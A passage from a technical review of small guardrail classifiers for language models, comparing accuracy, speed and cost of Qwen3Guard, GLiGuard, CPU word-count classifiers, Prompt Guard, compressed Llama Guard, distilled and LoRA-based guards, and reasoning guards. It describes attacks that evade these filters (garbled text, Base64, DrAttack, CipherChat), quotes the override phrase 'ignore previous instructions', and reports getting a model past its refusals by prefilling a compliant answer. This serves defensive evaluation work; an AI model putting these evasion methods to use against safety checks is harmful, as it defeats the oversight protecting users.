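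A comparison can also favour a new model by tuning only that model. *PGuard* sets its own model's thresholds on held-out validation data but runs Qwen3Guard only in strict mode. Strict mode is a legitimate setting, but it is poorly suited to permissive test sets. A fairer comparison would choose Qwen3Guard's mode using the same validation data.

### Why size predicts little across families

The Qwen team also tested other developers' models. Its results on two prompt sets show almost no relation between size and F1.

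| Model | Parameters | ToxicChat | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 0.6B | 65.1 | 87.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose | 0.6B | 77.7 | 85.1 |
| WildGuard | 7B | 70.8 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 8B | 68.9 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose | 8B | 82.8 | 85.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8B | 53.8 | 76.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 9B | 69.4 | 54.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 51.3 | 73.0 |
| ShieldGemma | 27B | 72.9 | 54.3 |

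Training data partly explains the difference. WildGuard's developers made its training set and WildGuardTest together, so the test resembles the training data. The range of harms each model covers also matters. ShieldGemma's developers advertise only four categories of harm, and a model limited to four categories will miss other harms in a broader test set. ShieldGemma 9B outscores WildGuard on OpenAI's moderation set, 82.1 to 72.1, but WildGuard leads on Aegis, 89.4 to 70.3. Neither result is much evidence of what a 7B or 9B model can achieve.

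The 2026 comparison by Artificial Analysis and NVIDIA covers newer models. Each model classified 7,232 prompts and no replies, with 1,699 prompts from WildGuardTest, 5,083 from ToxicChat and all 450 from XSTest. The headline score is the plain average of the three F1 scores, so one XSTest prompt counts as much as about eleven ToxicChat prompts. This gives heavy weight to harmless questions that sound dangerous. The testers timed almost all the models on B200-class GPUs, which are much newer than the A100.

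Artificial Analysis concludes from its comparison that no single guardrail model is best for every product. The comparison supports few conclusions about size, though. It includes two sizes each of gpt-oss-safeguard and the general-purpose gpt-oss, but only the 8B version of Qwen3Guard. None of the models with a stated size has fewer than 4B parameters. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model*, for example, is based on Google's Gemma 3 4B. The comparison therefore cannot show whether a model below 1B would have been good enough.

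NVIDIA had several of its own models in the study. Artificial Analysis states that it carried out the analysis independently, and it published its prompts so others can check the set-up. Some of its choices still affect the ranking. It ran NVIDIA's models, WildGuard and Llama Guard with their own documented templates, but wrote the policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma itself. The ShieldGemma policy was broader than the four categories the model's developers advertise. Artificial Analysis also counted every answer as either "safe" or "unsafe". Counting Qwen3Guard's "controversial" answers as unsafe instead of safe would lower its average across the three test sets by about 3.5 points, based on the Qwen team's scores on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest and assuming its XSTest score stays the same.

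### Encoder classifiers

The language models discussed so far are decoders, which read text from left to right and write an answer. An encoder reads the whole text at once, so each token can draw on the tokens both before and after it. A small additional network then turns the result into scores instead of a written answer. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues at the company Fastino Labs built a classifier of this kind with 0.3B parameters, described in *GLiGuard* (2026).

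GLiGuard receives its possible labels as part of the input. The software first writes out the tasks and labels, placing a special marker before each label, and then adds the text to be checked. The encoder processes everything in one pass and produces a vector (a list of numbers) at each marker. Because the marker could draw on the whole input, its vector reflects both the label and the text. A small two-layer network ψ then turns the vector *e* of label *i* into a score:

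*s*ᵢ = ψ(*e*ᵢ)

If the labels exclude each other, as "safe" and "unsafe" do, the model converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

A text can belong to several harm categories at once, so the model converts each category's score *s*ᵢ into a separate probability, 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*s*ᵢ)), and assigns every category whose probability is above 0.5. In one pass, it can predict whether a text is safe, which of 14 harm categories and 11 jailbreak strategies apply, and whether a reply is a refusal. A decoder that generates its answer as text would need extra tokens for each of these predictions.

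Zaratiana and colleagues report that GLiGuard, a compact encoder, averaged an F1 of 87.7 on five sets of English prompts. PolyGuard, with 7B parameters, scored highest at 89.4, and Qwen3Guard 8B scored 88.7. On four sets of replies, GLiGuard scored 82.7, second to Qwen3Guard 8B at 84.1. The team concludes from these results that compact encoders can approach the accuracy of models 23 to 90 times larger.

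The evidence for prompts is fairly good, although it applies more to small models in general than to encoders. The comparison left out Qwen3Guard 0.6B, which averages 87.4 on the same five datasets in the same strict mode. It also left out ToxicChat, where the Qwen3Guard sizes differ most. Strict mode also lowered the 8B model's average, which would be 91.2 with the better mode on each dataset.

The evidence is weaker for replies because GLiGuard's average depends on one test set, SafeRLHF, where it scored 84.5, 14 points more than any other model. On the other three sets, it averages 82.1, against 88.6 for Qwen3Guard 8B and 86.9 for the 0.6B version. The SafeRLHF result may partly reflect a difference in scoring. Zaratiana and colleagues describe their scores as macro-averaged F1, the mean of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless items. But the scores they list for other models match the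 Qwen team's figures, which appear to be F1 for harmful items only. A model that rarely flags items, and so misses much of the harm, can score considerably higher on macro-averaged F1.

GLiGuard was weakest on XSTest replies, where it scored 74.3 and Qwen3Guard 8B scored 92.1. Its developers found that it gives too much weight to single words relative to their context. It flagged "What is your least favorite part about family gatherings?" as hateful, and flagged a harmless marketing request because the request opened with a phrase common in jailbreaks. It also missed some harmful requests inside long fictional stories. The developers attribute some errors to the test labels, such as one test set's labeling of a request to find a hit man as safe.

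### What the encoder saves in time

GLiGuard's developers measured its speed themselves on an A100 GPU. One check took 26 ms for 64 tokens and 73 ms for 1,024 tokens. Qwen3Guard 8B took 426 and 486 ms, which gives the advertised speed-up of up to 16.6 times. However, the decoder models ran on general-purpose software, and one result looks wrong. Qwen3Guard 4B processed about 2.3 texts per second at every batch size from 1 to 16, while the larger 8B model's throughput rose from 2.5 to 19 texts per second.

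On short texts, ShieldGemma 27B took 85 ms, much less than either Qwen3Guard model, because it generates only one token. An encoder's speed advantage over a decoder that generates one token therefore comes mostly from the encoder's smaller size.

The most useful comparison for GLiGuard would be Qwen3Guard 0.6B, which is about as accurate on prompts. In batches of eight, GLiGuard processed 203 texts per second, or about 5 ms per text. *RealGuard* reports 33 ms per text for Qwen3Guard 0.6B at the same batch size. The two teams' figures for the 8B model are close, at 71 and 64 ms, so their test conditions were probably similar enough for a rough comparison. On these figures, GLiGuard would be about seven times as fast as the 0.6B decoder, which would still save a busy service a lot of processing time.

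*GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes a classifier from a second family of encoders that also finds personal data in the same pass. It reaches an average F1 of 76.9 on public safety tests. However, the paper acknowledges that larger decoders are still better at judging replies, transferring to other languages and handling cases that require reading a longer context.

### How far a small model can replace a large one

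For ordinary English prompts, a good model with fewer than 1B parameters scores within about 2 F1 points of an 8B model from the same family. The gap grows to about 5 points on ToxicChat and to more than 10 in languages with little coverage. Above 4B, the gains on English prompts and on replies are too small to distinguish reliably from the effects of random seeds and label conventions.

Most of these tests resemble the training data. GuardReasoner and *RealGuard*'s own models were trained on data from the same collections as four of the test sets, ToxicChat, WildGuardTest, Aegis and BeaverTails. GLiGuard was trained on WildGuard's training data. When a small model matches a large one on such tests, it may have learned patterns specific to one data set. The language results suggest that size helps more on unfamiliar material, but in those tests both the wording and the language are unfamiliar.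 Testing every size of one model family on newly written English prompts would isolate the effect of unfamiliar wording.

The false positive rates in these comparisons are also far higher than a live service could accept. *RealGuard* reports that Qwen3Guard 8B in strict mode caught about 95% of harmful prompts and judged 86% of all prompts correctly. Because the 86% is an average over harmful and harmless prompts, the model must have wrongly flagged more than 14% of the harmless ones, although many of these were borderline by design. In loose mode, recall fell to 78% and, by the same reasoning, the false positive rate was below 9%. Both rates are far above the 0.1% that Anthropic used to calibrate its exchange classifier.

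Model size may matter more when false alarms must be kept rare, based on *RealGuard*'s figures. In loose mode, the 8B model caught only 1 point more harm than the 0.6B model, but its overall accuracy was 1.5 points higher, so it must have passed at least 1.5 points more of the harmless prompts. It is unknown whether that advantage persists at much lower false positive rates, because the comparisons use each model's default verdicts. Testers would have to use the probability behind each verdict to set every model's threshold to the same low false positive rate on harmless traffic, then compare recall.

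OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, despite that model's size and reasoning. An operator with a stable policy and enough examples of its own may therefore improve accuracy more by labelling more data than by using a larger model, and the extra data does not make each check slower.

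## Small classifiers for ordinary processors and phones

The guardrail models described so far mostly run on data-centre GPUs, which cost several times as much per hour as ordinary servers. Some developers instead use much simpler classifiers that run on an ordinary processor (CPU) in a few milliseconds. Others compress a language model to fit in a phone's memory. Both approaches can match larger models on English text that resembles the training data. They are less accurate mainly on unfamiliar attacks and in other languages, so a standard English benchmark may not reveal the difference.

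### Classifiers that count words

The simplest classifiers turn a text into a long list of numbers, one for each word or short phrase in a fixed vocabulary. The usual weighting is called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). It gives the word *w* in the text *d* the value

value(*w*, *d*) = count of *w* in *d* × log(*n* ÷ *n*_w)

where *n* is the number of training texts and *n*_w the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every text gets a value of 0, and one that occurs in 1% of them gets about 4.6 per occurrence. Developers can also count short sequences of characters, which still partly match when a word is misspelt.

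A support vector machine (SVM) multiplies each value by a learned weight and adds the results. Training chooses the weights that separate harmful from harmless examples by the widest margin. Boosted trees are a long series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. With both methods, a word that did not appear in the training texts has no effect on the score.

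Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested such classifiers on jailbreak detection and built them into a system called GuardChain. They gathered prompts from nine public sources and had 43,523 left after removing duplicates, 55% of them attacks. They ran three tests:

- **Familiar sources:** they mixed all nine sources, trained on 70% of the prompts and tested on 5,924 others.
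- **Unfamiliar sources:** they trained on four sources and tested on 3,296 prompts from the other five.
- **Garbled text:** they took the prompts of the first test, swapped letters for similar-looking digits, misspelt words and inserted invisible characters.

For comparison, they fine-tuned three neural networks that need a GPU: Google's Gemma-2B, the encoder DeBERTa-v3, and Mamba-130M, a small language model that updates a fixed-size summary of the text with each token. The table gives F1 and the time for a single request.

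| Classifier | Hardware | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Garbled | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on words | CPU | 0.964 | 0.424 | 0.910 | 3.4 ms |
| Boosted trees | CPU | 0.968 | 0.412 | 0.948 | 49.4 ms |
| DeBERTa-v3 | GPU | 0.963 | 0.645 | 0.684 | 27.5 ms |
| Gemma-2B | GPU | 0.974 | 0.795 | 0.687 | 48.5 ms |
| Mamba-130M | GPU | 0.960 | 0.981 | 0.927 | 24.3 ms |
| Flagging everything | none | 0.697 | 0.985 | 0.697 | none |

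On prompts from familiar sources, the boosted trees scored within one point of Gemma-2B. They missed 4.1% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the harmless prompts, which is far too many for a filter that blocks live traffic.

### Confident mistakes on unfamiliar attacks

Every CPU classifier scored an F1 below 0.43 on prompts from unfamiliar sources. This test set has 3,196 attacks and only 100 harmless prompts, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.985. Recall and false alarms are therefore more informative than F1 here. The boosted trees caught 26% of the attacks and flagged about 3 of the 100 harmless prompts, while Gemma-2B caught 67% and flagged about 21.

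The training sources contain many long jailbreak templates, while AdvBench, HarmBench and the other test sources consist largely of plain harmful requests. The trees probably learned the stock phrases of those templates, which don't appear in a short harmful request.

Majhi and colleagues call the resulting failure confident miscalibration. GuardChain treats scores between 0.35 and 0.65 as uncertain and passes those prompts to a stronger model. But many of the missed attacks scored below 0.35, so the system let them through without a second check. According to the study, the CPU stage confidently classified 72% of the attacks as harmless.

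The true share of confident misses must be lower than 72%, because that figure covers all 2,307 attacks that the CPU stage missed. The GPU stage later caught 397 of these, which the CPU stage must have passed on as doubtful. That leaves at most 1,910 confident misses, or 60% of all attacks.

Mamba had a recall of 97.5% on the test of unfamiliar sources, but it also flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts. The sources may not have been unfamiliar to it, because Majhi and colleagues used the same trained version of Mamba for all three tests, so its training data probably included prompts from all nine sources. When they trained other classifiers on the full mixture, Gemma-2B scored 0.997 on the same test and even the boosted trees scored 0.99.

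### Garbled text

The CPU classifiers did better on garbled text, where boosted trees scored 26 points higher than Gemma-2B. Both Gemma-2B and DeBERTa-v3 scored slightly worse than a classifier that flags everything.

However, an appendix to the study reports an F1 of only 0.35 for the boosted trees on the same garbled test. Training data would explain the discrepancy, since the trees behind the headline result had apparently trained on garbled prompts and those in the appendix only on clean ones. Gemma-2B, which scored 0.69, had apparently also trained only on clean prompts. If so, the 26-point lead reflects garbled training examples more than any strength of word counting. Mamba, which did train on garbled prompts, scored 0.927.

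### The GuardChain pipeline and its costs

GuardChain checks each prompt with a list of fixed text patterns, then with boosted trees, and finally with Mamba if the trees' result is uncertain. On prompts from unfamiliar sources, the patterns and trees alone reach an F1 of 0.435. Running Mamba on the 20% of prompts with uncertain results raises this to 0.573. The share of attacks caught rises from 28% to 40%, and false alarms rise from 3 to 7 of the 100 harmless prompts.

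On familiar sources, the pipeline performs worse than the trees alone. Putting the pattern list first lowers F1 from 0.968 to 0.909, and adding Mamba raises it only to 0.911 because just 1.9% of the prompts reach that stage. The pattern list classifies 18% of the prompts and saves about 17 ms on average, but later stages cannot correct its mistakes.

The study's cost figures differ because they compare different pairs of classifiers. It describes CPU classifiers as costing about one-fifth as much as GPU models, and elsewhere states that GPU models cost 45 or 80 times more.

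| Classifier | Time per request | Server price per hour | Cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on words | 3.4 ms | $0.202 | $0.17 |
| Boosted trees | 49.4 ms | $0.202 | $2.77 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 27.5 ms | $1.006 | $7.68 |
| Gemma-2B | 48.5 ms | $1.006 | $13.54 |

Gemma-2B costs 4.9 times as much as boosted trees, 80 times as much as the SVM, and DeBERTa-v3 costs 45 times as much as the SVM. The trees take as long as Gemma-2B, so their whole advantage comes from the cheaper server. The SVM also saves time and has almost the same F1 on familiar prompts, which makes it the better choice for most operators who want a cheap first check. (By the study's own method, the SVM should cost $0.19, which would lower the ratios to 41 and 72.)

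These costs are rough estimates because Majhi and colleagues timed the classifiers on a 32-core server and an A100, then applied the rental prices of smaller machines. They also timed one request at a time. A busy service could batch GPU requests, which would narrow the cost gap.

A small neural network can still be unsuitable for a CPU. Mamba has only 130 million parameters but took 1.7 seconds per prompt on eight CPU threads because the software fell back to a slow general-purpose routine. At that speed, a million checks would cost $336, about 50 times as much as on a GPU.

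Word counting also works better for some tasks than others. For finding personal data, a simple classifier that used only 100 words and phrases reached an F1 of 0.988. For hate speech, boosted trees scored 0.872 and a fine-tuned Gemma-2B scored 0.915. All of these tests were in English, and a vocabulary learned from English texts is of little use for prompts in other languages.

### Prompt Guard and other ready-made models

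An operator without training data might prefer a small model that needs no further training. Meta's Prompt Guard is an encoder with 86 million parameters, designed to be small enough to run on a CPU. It classifies prompts as harmless text, jailbreaks or injections, which are commands an attacker hides in material such as a web page. In tests by Majhi and colleagues, it caught 99% of the attacks from familiar sources but also flagged 95% of the harmless prompts. When the text was garbled, it caught only 4.5% of the attacks.

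The false alarms probably make the classifier look worse than it is. Majhi and colleagues counted both the "injection" and the "jailbreak" label as unsafe, but the injection label is meant for documents and web pages, where any command is suspicious. Users routinely give chatbots commands, so counting only the jailbreak label would have been a fairer test.

Llama Guard 3-1B, a small language model from Meta, flagged no attacks in any of the three tests. Majhi and colleagues say this is because it screens for harmful content, and a phrase like "ignore previous instructions" is not harmful in itself. That could explain misses on jailbreak templates. But the unfamiliar sources are mostly plain harmful requests, which the model was built to detect, so a fault in the test set-up seems more likely.

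### Sentence embeddings with a small classifier

A sentence embedding represents the meaning of a text as a short list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers even if they share few words. *Reflex-Guard* uses an embedding model with 33 million parameters, which produces a vector for each token and averages them into a single vector **x** of 384 numbers. A small classifier then turns this vector into a probability of harm. With logistic regression, the simplest of the seven classifiers tested, the probability is

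*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(**w** · **x** + *b*)))

where the weights **w** and the constant *b* come from training. The system blocks a prompt if *p* is at least 0.25.

The training set combined 13,000 harmful prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data with 13,000 harmless ones from AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions. The best classifier, a form of boosted trees, caught 95.9% of harmful prompts from other sources. Its precision of 95.2% implies it flagged about 6% of the harmless prompts.

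The classifier caught all 60 prompts that ended in a string of meaningless tokens, but attacks that disguise the meaning of a request were harder to detect. It caught only 7% of prompts written in Base64, a code that represents text as letters and digits, but 100% after the developers added a step that decodes them first. It caught none of 60 prompts made with DrAttack, which breaks up a harmful request and places the pieces in a harmless-looking template.

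The developers report that lowering the threshold to 0.03 catches every DrAttack prompt without any false alarms, but their figures contradict this. Most DrAttack prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023, below the threshold. The developers also report that no harmless prompt scored above 0.027, but the same classifier's precision implies that many scored above 0.25. An operator should not rely on a lower threshold to stop this attack.

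The evidence for other languages is also weak. Nearly a third of the harmful test prompts are in Bengali, but there is no separate score for them. All the harmless prompts come from AlpacaEval, an English collection, and the embedding model was made for English. A classifier could score well on such a test just by flagging Bengali text.

*Reflex-Guard* runs locally, so prompts need not go to an outside company, but its published time of about 38 ms was measured on a T4, an inexpensive data-centre GPU. Embedding the prompt takes 35 ms of that time. For a 100-token prompt, the embedding model needs only about 7 billion operations, which the T4 can do in around a millisecond, so most of the time is probably software overhead. The system might therefore be nearly as fast on a good CPU, but this would need to be tested. The paper's times for competing systems, such as 255 ms for Llama Guard 2,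 come from other publications and different hardware.

### Pruning and quantising a guardrail model

A compressed language model captures more about language than word counts do. The 2024 survey *LLM for Mobile* lists pruning, quantisation and distillation among the main compression methods. Pruning removes parts of a trained model, and distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one.

Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues at Meta combined all three techniques to fit a guardrail model onto a phone (*Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, 2024). They started from a general-purpose model with about 1.2 billion parameters. On the phone, that model takes up as much space as one with 1.5 billion parameters, because the phone software cannot share one table of weights between the input and output layers.

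| Step | Size afterwards |
|---|---|
| Original model, 16 bits per weight | 2.8 GB |
| Remove 4 of 16 layers and 22% of the inner neurons in the others | 2.1 GB |
| Store most weights with 4 bits | 0.9 GB |
| Store the table of input tokens with 4 bits | 0.5 GB |
| Cut the output layer from 128,000 tokens to 20 | 0.4 GB |

To choose which layers to remove, the team measured how similar each layer's output was to its input:

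similarity = (**x**_in · **x**_out) ÷ (‖**x**_in‖ × ‖**x**_out‖)

If the result is close to 1, the layer hardly changes the vector passing through it, and the model can work without that layer. The team also removed the neurons with the weakest average activity within the remaining layers.

Quantisation replaces each weight θ with one of 16 evenly spaced values:

*Q*(θ) = *s* × round(θ ÷ *s*), with *s* = largest |θ| in the group ÷ 7.5

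The rounded number must lie between −8 and 7, so it fits into 4 bits. Each group of 256 weights has its own step size *s*. If the largest weight in a group is 0.15, the step is 0.02, and a weight of 0.047 becomes 0.04. The team applied this rounding during training so the model could adapt to the errors. Rounding the table of input tokens without further training had little effect on accuracy.

The final step in the table removes the output tokens that Llama Guard doesn't use, which saves 131 MB without changing its verdicts. Llama Guard only needs words such as "safe" and "unsafe" and the numbers of its harm categories. This step works only for a classifier, because a chatbot must be able to write any token.

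Finally, the team trained the compressed model to imitate an 8B version of Llama Guard, which raised F1 by 1.3 points compared with ordinary training. The next table compares this model with the uncompressed 1B model and the 8B model on Meta's internal test. Each cell gives F1 and then the false positive rate.

| Language | 8B, 14.9 GB | 1B, 2.8 GB | Compressed, 0.4 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.939 / 4.0% | 0.899 / 9.0% | 0.904 / 8.4% |
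| French | 0.943 / 3.6% | 0.939 / 1.2% | 0.873 / 7.2% |
| German | 0.877 / 3.2% | 0.851 / 6.0% | 0.847 / 13.5% |
| Portuguese | 0.860 / 6.0% | 0.798 / 10.8% | 0.844 / 11.2% |
| Hindi | 0.871 / 5.0% | 0.815 / 8.8% | 0.782 / 10.4% |
| Indonesian | 0.915 / 4.8% | 0.875 / 8.3% | 0.833 / 12.1% |
| Average of 8 languages other than English | 0.888 / 4.0% | 0.854 / 8.1% | 0.845 / 10.9% |

In English, the compressed model is as accurate as one seven times its size. In the other eight languages, average F1 falls by only a point, but the false positive rate rises in six and falls in none. Fedorov and colleagues nevertheless state that the compressed model has a better F1 and false positive rate in five of the eight. An operator who looked only at F1 would miss most of the decline in performance. German speakers, for example, would see more than twice as many false alarms as before.

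### Speed on actual phones

Fedorov and colleagues ran the compressed model on the CPU of a Motorola Razr phone. The model generated at least 30 tokens per second, and the first token appeared within 2.5 seconds. The first token gives the verdict, so this initial delay matters far more than the generation speed. A chatbot that waited for the check before showing its reply would feel slow, but the phone could instead run the check while the user reads.

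Phones can now hold much larger models. In 2024, researchers still considered a model with 7 billion parameters too large for phones, even at 8 bits per weight. *Llama-Mobile* (2026) describes a general-purpose model with 11 billion parameters that runs on a Pixel 8a, a mid-range phone. At about 2.7 bits per weight, it takes up 3.73 GB, while an 8-bit version does not fit in the phone's memory. The model generates 3.8 tokens per second on the phone and 36.8 on a Graviton4, an ordinary server processor without a GPU.

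At that speed, a guardrail model of similar size could write a three-token verdict in less than a second. But the measurement excludes reading the prompt, which is most of the computation in a guardrail check. If reading time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, an 8B guardrail model would need up to 18 seconds for a prompt that the compressed Llama Guard processes in 2.5 seconds. On a phone, processor speed would then be a tighter limit than memory.

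### Distilling a guardrail model

Distillation can also transfer a guardrail model's judgement to a smaller model of a different design. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024), in *HarmAug*, used Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, to train a DeBERTa encoder with 435 million. The large model is called the teacher and the small one the student. Training minimises

loss = (1 − λ) × *D*(teacher, student) + λ × *E*(label, student)

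where *D* measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and *E* measures its error on the labels in the training set. The team set λ to 0.5, so both counted equally.

Existing collections contain a limited range of harmful requests, so Lee and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 more to train the student. The model usually refused, but it complied 97% of the time when they supplied the first words of a compliant answer. Other models wrote replies to these requests, and the teacher labelled the results. The table gives the student's F1 on four test sets after training with and without the additional examples.

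| Test set | Teacher, 8B | Student without extra examples | Student with extra examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation set | 0.806 | 0.709 | 0.724 |
| ToxicChat | 0.486 | 0.612 | 0.628 |
| HarmBench | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.833 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.685 | 0.751 | 0.758 |
| Average | 0.708 | 0.727 | 0.736 |

The student beats its teacher on average, but mainly because it also learned from the labelled training data of WildGuardMix, the collection that includes WildGuardTest. On OpenAI's moderation set it scores 8 points lower than the teacher. The extra examples raised average F1 by less than a point. They improved ranking more, which matters to operators who set their own threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall, rose from 0.796 to 0.836.

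On an A100, the student used 3.4 GB of memory at its peak, compared with 28.8 GB for the teacher, and took a quarter of the time per token. Lee and colleagues report that the student needed 0.6% as many operations as the teacher. But their operation count for the teacher is about eight times what the teacher's size implies, so the true percentage is probably closer to 5%.

Shrinking the student further reduces accuracy quickly. With the same training data, average F1 falls from 0.736 at 435 million parameters to 0.709 at 184 million, 0.678 at 142 million and 0.644 at 71 million. The smallest student scores only 0.432 on ToxicChat. The model's design also matters. A decoder with 494 million parameters scored 0.691, well below the 435-million-parameter encoder.

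Distillation also passes on the teacher's weaknesses. Neither the teacher nor the student could reliably detect CipherChat, an attack that writes harmful requests as numerical character codes. Lee and colleagues then trained both models further on 25 examples of the attack mixed with ordinary data. The student learned to detect most of these attacks in half the training time, while the teacher still struggled. Because the test used only 25 examples, it is weak evidence about other ciphers, but it suggests that a small model needs less training to update when a new attack appears.

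In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a generator to write artificial examples that are difficult for a classifier, then trained the classifier on them. They report that small models trained this way can match or surpass larger ones at content moderation.

### Sharing the weights of the guarded model

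A phone that already runs a chatbot can use the chatbot's own weights for the guardrail. Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Guard*, at Samsung, did this with adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how an existing model processes text. For a weight matrix *W*, the guardrail uses

*W*′ = *W* + (α ÷ *r*) × *A* × *B*

where α is a fixed scaling factor and *A* and *B* are narrow matrices, with *r* columns and *r* rows respectively. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and *r* is 32, as in LoRA-Guard, the adapter needs about 260,000 weights instead of 16.8 million. The phone switches the adapters on to check a text and off to write a reply, so the chatbot's answers stay exactly the same.

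The whole guardrail adds about 10 million parameters to an 8B chatbot and 3 million to a 1B one. At 16 bits per weight, that is 20 MB and 6 MB, compared with 440 MB for the compressed Llama Guard.

| Guardrail | Extra parameters | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-Guard on a 1B chatbot | 3 million | 85% | 16% | 0.87 |
| LoRA-Guard on an 8B chatbot | 10 million | 88% | 15% | 0.88 |
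| Llama Guard 3-1B | 1 billion | 49% | 3% | 0.65 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 8 billion | 52% | 3% | 0.68 |

These results come from BeaverTails, a collection of prompts and replies. Elesedy and colleagues had also trained LoRA-Guard on BeaverTails, whereas Llama Guard had not been tuned to its labels. LoRA-Guard caught far more harmful content than Llama Guard but raised five times as many false alarms, and a lower effective threshold may explain part of this difference. In a fairer comparison, LoRA-Guard performed about as well as an earlier 8B Llama Guard that Meta had fine-tuned on BeaverTails.

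LoRA-Guard shares the chatbot's weights, which saves memory but little computation. Its adapters change the calculations inside the model, so the phone has to process the text a second time with the adapters on. With an 8B chatbot, each check takes about as much computation as a separate 8B guardrail model would. LoRA-Guard therefore suits devices with little memory if some delay is acceptable.

Adapters can also make an existing guardrail model more resistant to jailbreaks. *Gamma-Guard* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues) traces successful jailbreaks against guardrail models to shifts in the models' internal representations and adds small adapters to counteract them. The adapters increase the parameter count by less than 0.1% and latency by about 2%, but they lower accuracy on ordinary inputs by 8 points, a serious drawback where almost all traffic is harmless.

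## Guardrail models that reason before they answer

Some developers have the guardrail model write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which makes each check ten to twenty times slower. On standard tests, this adds little accuracy. Much of the gain seems to come from training on reasoning, so a model can keep that benefit without writing out its reasoning. Written reasoning helps more when an operator supplies a policy the model has not seen before, but it can make a classifier perform much worse at the low false positive rates that live services need.

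### What the reasoning is for

*GuardReasoner*, the usual reference point for reasoning guardrails, trained Llama models with 1B to 8B parameters on 127,000 examples containing 460,000 written reasoning steps, and then trained them further on pairs of answers to difficult examples. For each check, the model reasons about whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal and whether the reply is harmful.

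Reasoning should help with ambiguous requests, such as a student's question about how not to "bomb" a test, and with policies that differ from the model's training. In an example from NVIDIA, a user asks which supplements might lower cholesterol. The question is unsafe under the guardrail model's default policy but safe under a custom policy that allows general health advice, so the model has to apply the custom policy instead of its default. A human reviewer can also read the reasoning to check a disputed decision.

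Some of the text doesn't serve these purposes. In NVIDIA's example, the model answers the cholesterol question in a few sentences, but more than half of its words are about how to format the answer.

### Why writing takes so long

GuardReasoner 8B generates about 285 tokens per check. At 7.8 ms per token on an A100, this takes at least 2.2 seconds, compared with 51 ms to process a 1,000-token prompt. Generation therefore takes 98% of the time, although it accounts for 22% of the arithmetic.

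*RealGuard* reports 792 ms per input for batches of eight, so each user probably waits about six seconds. In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) measured 4.4 seconds per query on an H100.

The difference in compute is much smaller than the difference in time. For a 512-token prompt, a 1B reasoning model that caches the prompt needs about five times as much compute as a 395-million-parameter encoder. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) estimates a ratio of about 100, but its formula assumes that the reasoning model processes the whole prompt again for every token it writes.

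Developers can also shorten the reasoning. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) at NVIDIA trained one 8B model on reasoning of about 300 tokens and another on one-sentence summaries of about 15 tokens. Both models averaged an F1 of 84.1 on standard safety tests. Compared with a model without reasoning, the longer reasoning raised the average time per check by 171% and the shorter reasoning by 35%. They measured these times on eight GPUs that processed many requests at once. For a single request on an A100, 300 tokens would add at least 2.3 seconds and 15 tokens about 0.12 seconds.

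### Moving the reasoning into hidden states

Several research teams have tried to keep the reasoning but drop the text. A language model computes a hidden state, a long vector that reflects the text so far, before it chooses each token. Normally it turns this vector into a token and then reads the token as its next input. CoLaGuard, the model that Sai and colleagues built, skips the token and feeds the vector back in:

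next input = α × *h* + (1 − α) × *e*

Here *h* is the previous hidden state and *e* is the probability-weighted average of the vectors for the most likely next tokens. Language models are trained on token vectors, so mixing in *e* makes the input more like their training inputs. Sai and colleagues set α to 0.6. In the 8B model, a small extra network then adjusts the result.

They trained the model in stages:

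1. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write GuardReasoner's reasoning, followed by the labels.
2. They deleted the first reasoning step from each training example, put a hidden step in its place and trained the model again.
3. They repeated this until six hidden steps had replaced the first six written ones.
4. They deleted any reasoning text that was left in longer examples.

Training adjusts the hidden steps only to help the model predict the remaining text and the labels, without specifying what a step should contain.

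The finished CoLaGuard takes 342 ms per check instead of 4,408 ms, making it 12.9 times faster, and its F1 is practically unchanged. Sai and colleagues also report a 22.4-fold reduction in tokens, from 289.4 to 12.9. This count appears to leave out the six hidden steps, each of which needs a full pass through the weights. If those steps are included, the reduction is about 15-fold.

RealGuard starts from the finished GuardReasoner models and replaces their written reasoning with hidden steps one question at a time, first for the request, then for the refusal, then for the reply. After each hidden step, the model computes the probability that its reasoning is complete, and it stops when this exceeds 0.7 or after six steps. The 8B version uses 1.6 steps on average and then writes about 15 tokens to state its labels. It therefore spends most of its decoding time on the format of the answer,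 and a one-token verdict would probably save more time than any further cut in reasoning.

LR-Guard, described in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, learns from a teacher model called ARBITER, which writes the strongest harmless interpretation of a prompt, then the strongest harmful one, and then compares them. LR-Guard replaces these three texts with 32 special tokens at the end of the prompt, with 8 for each interpretation and 16 for the comparison. Training pulls the hidden states at these positions towards the teacher's hidden states for the corresponding text. The model processes all 32 tokens in parallel during prefill instead of taking hidden steps one after another, so they should add less than 2 ms on an A100.

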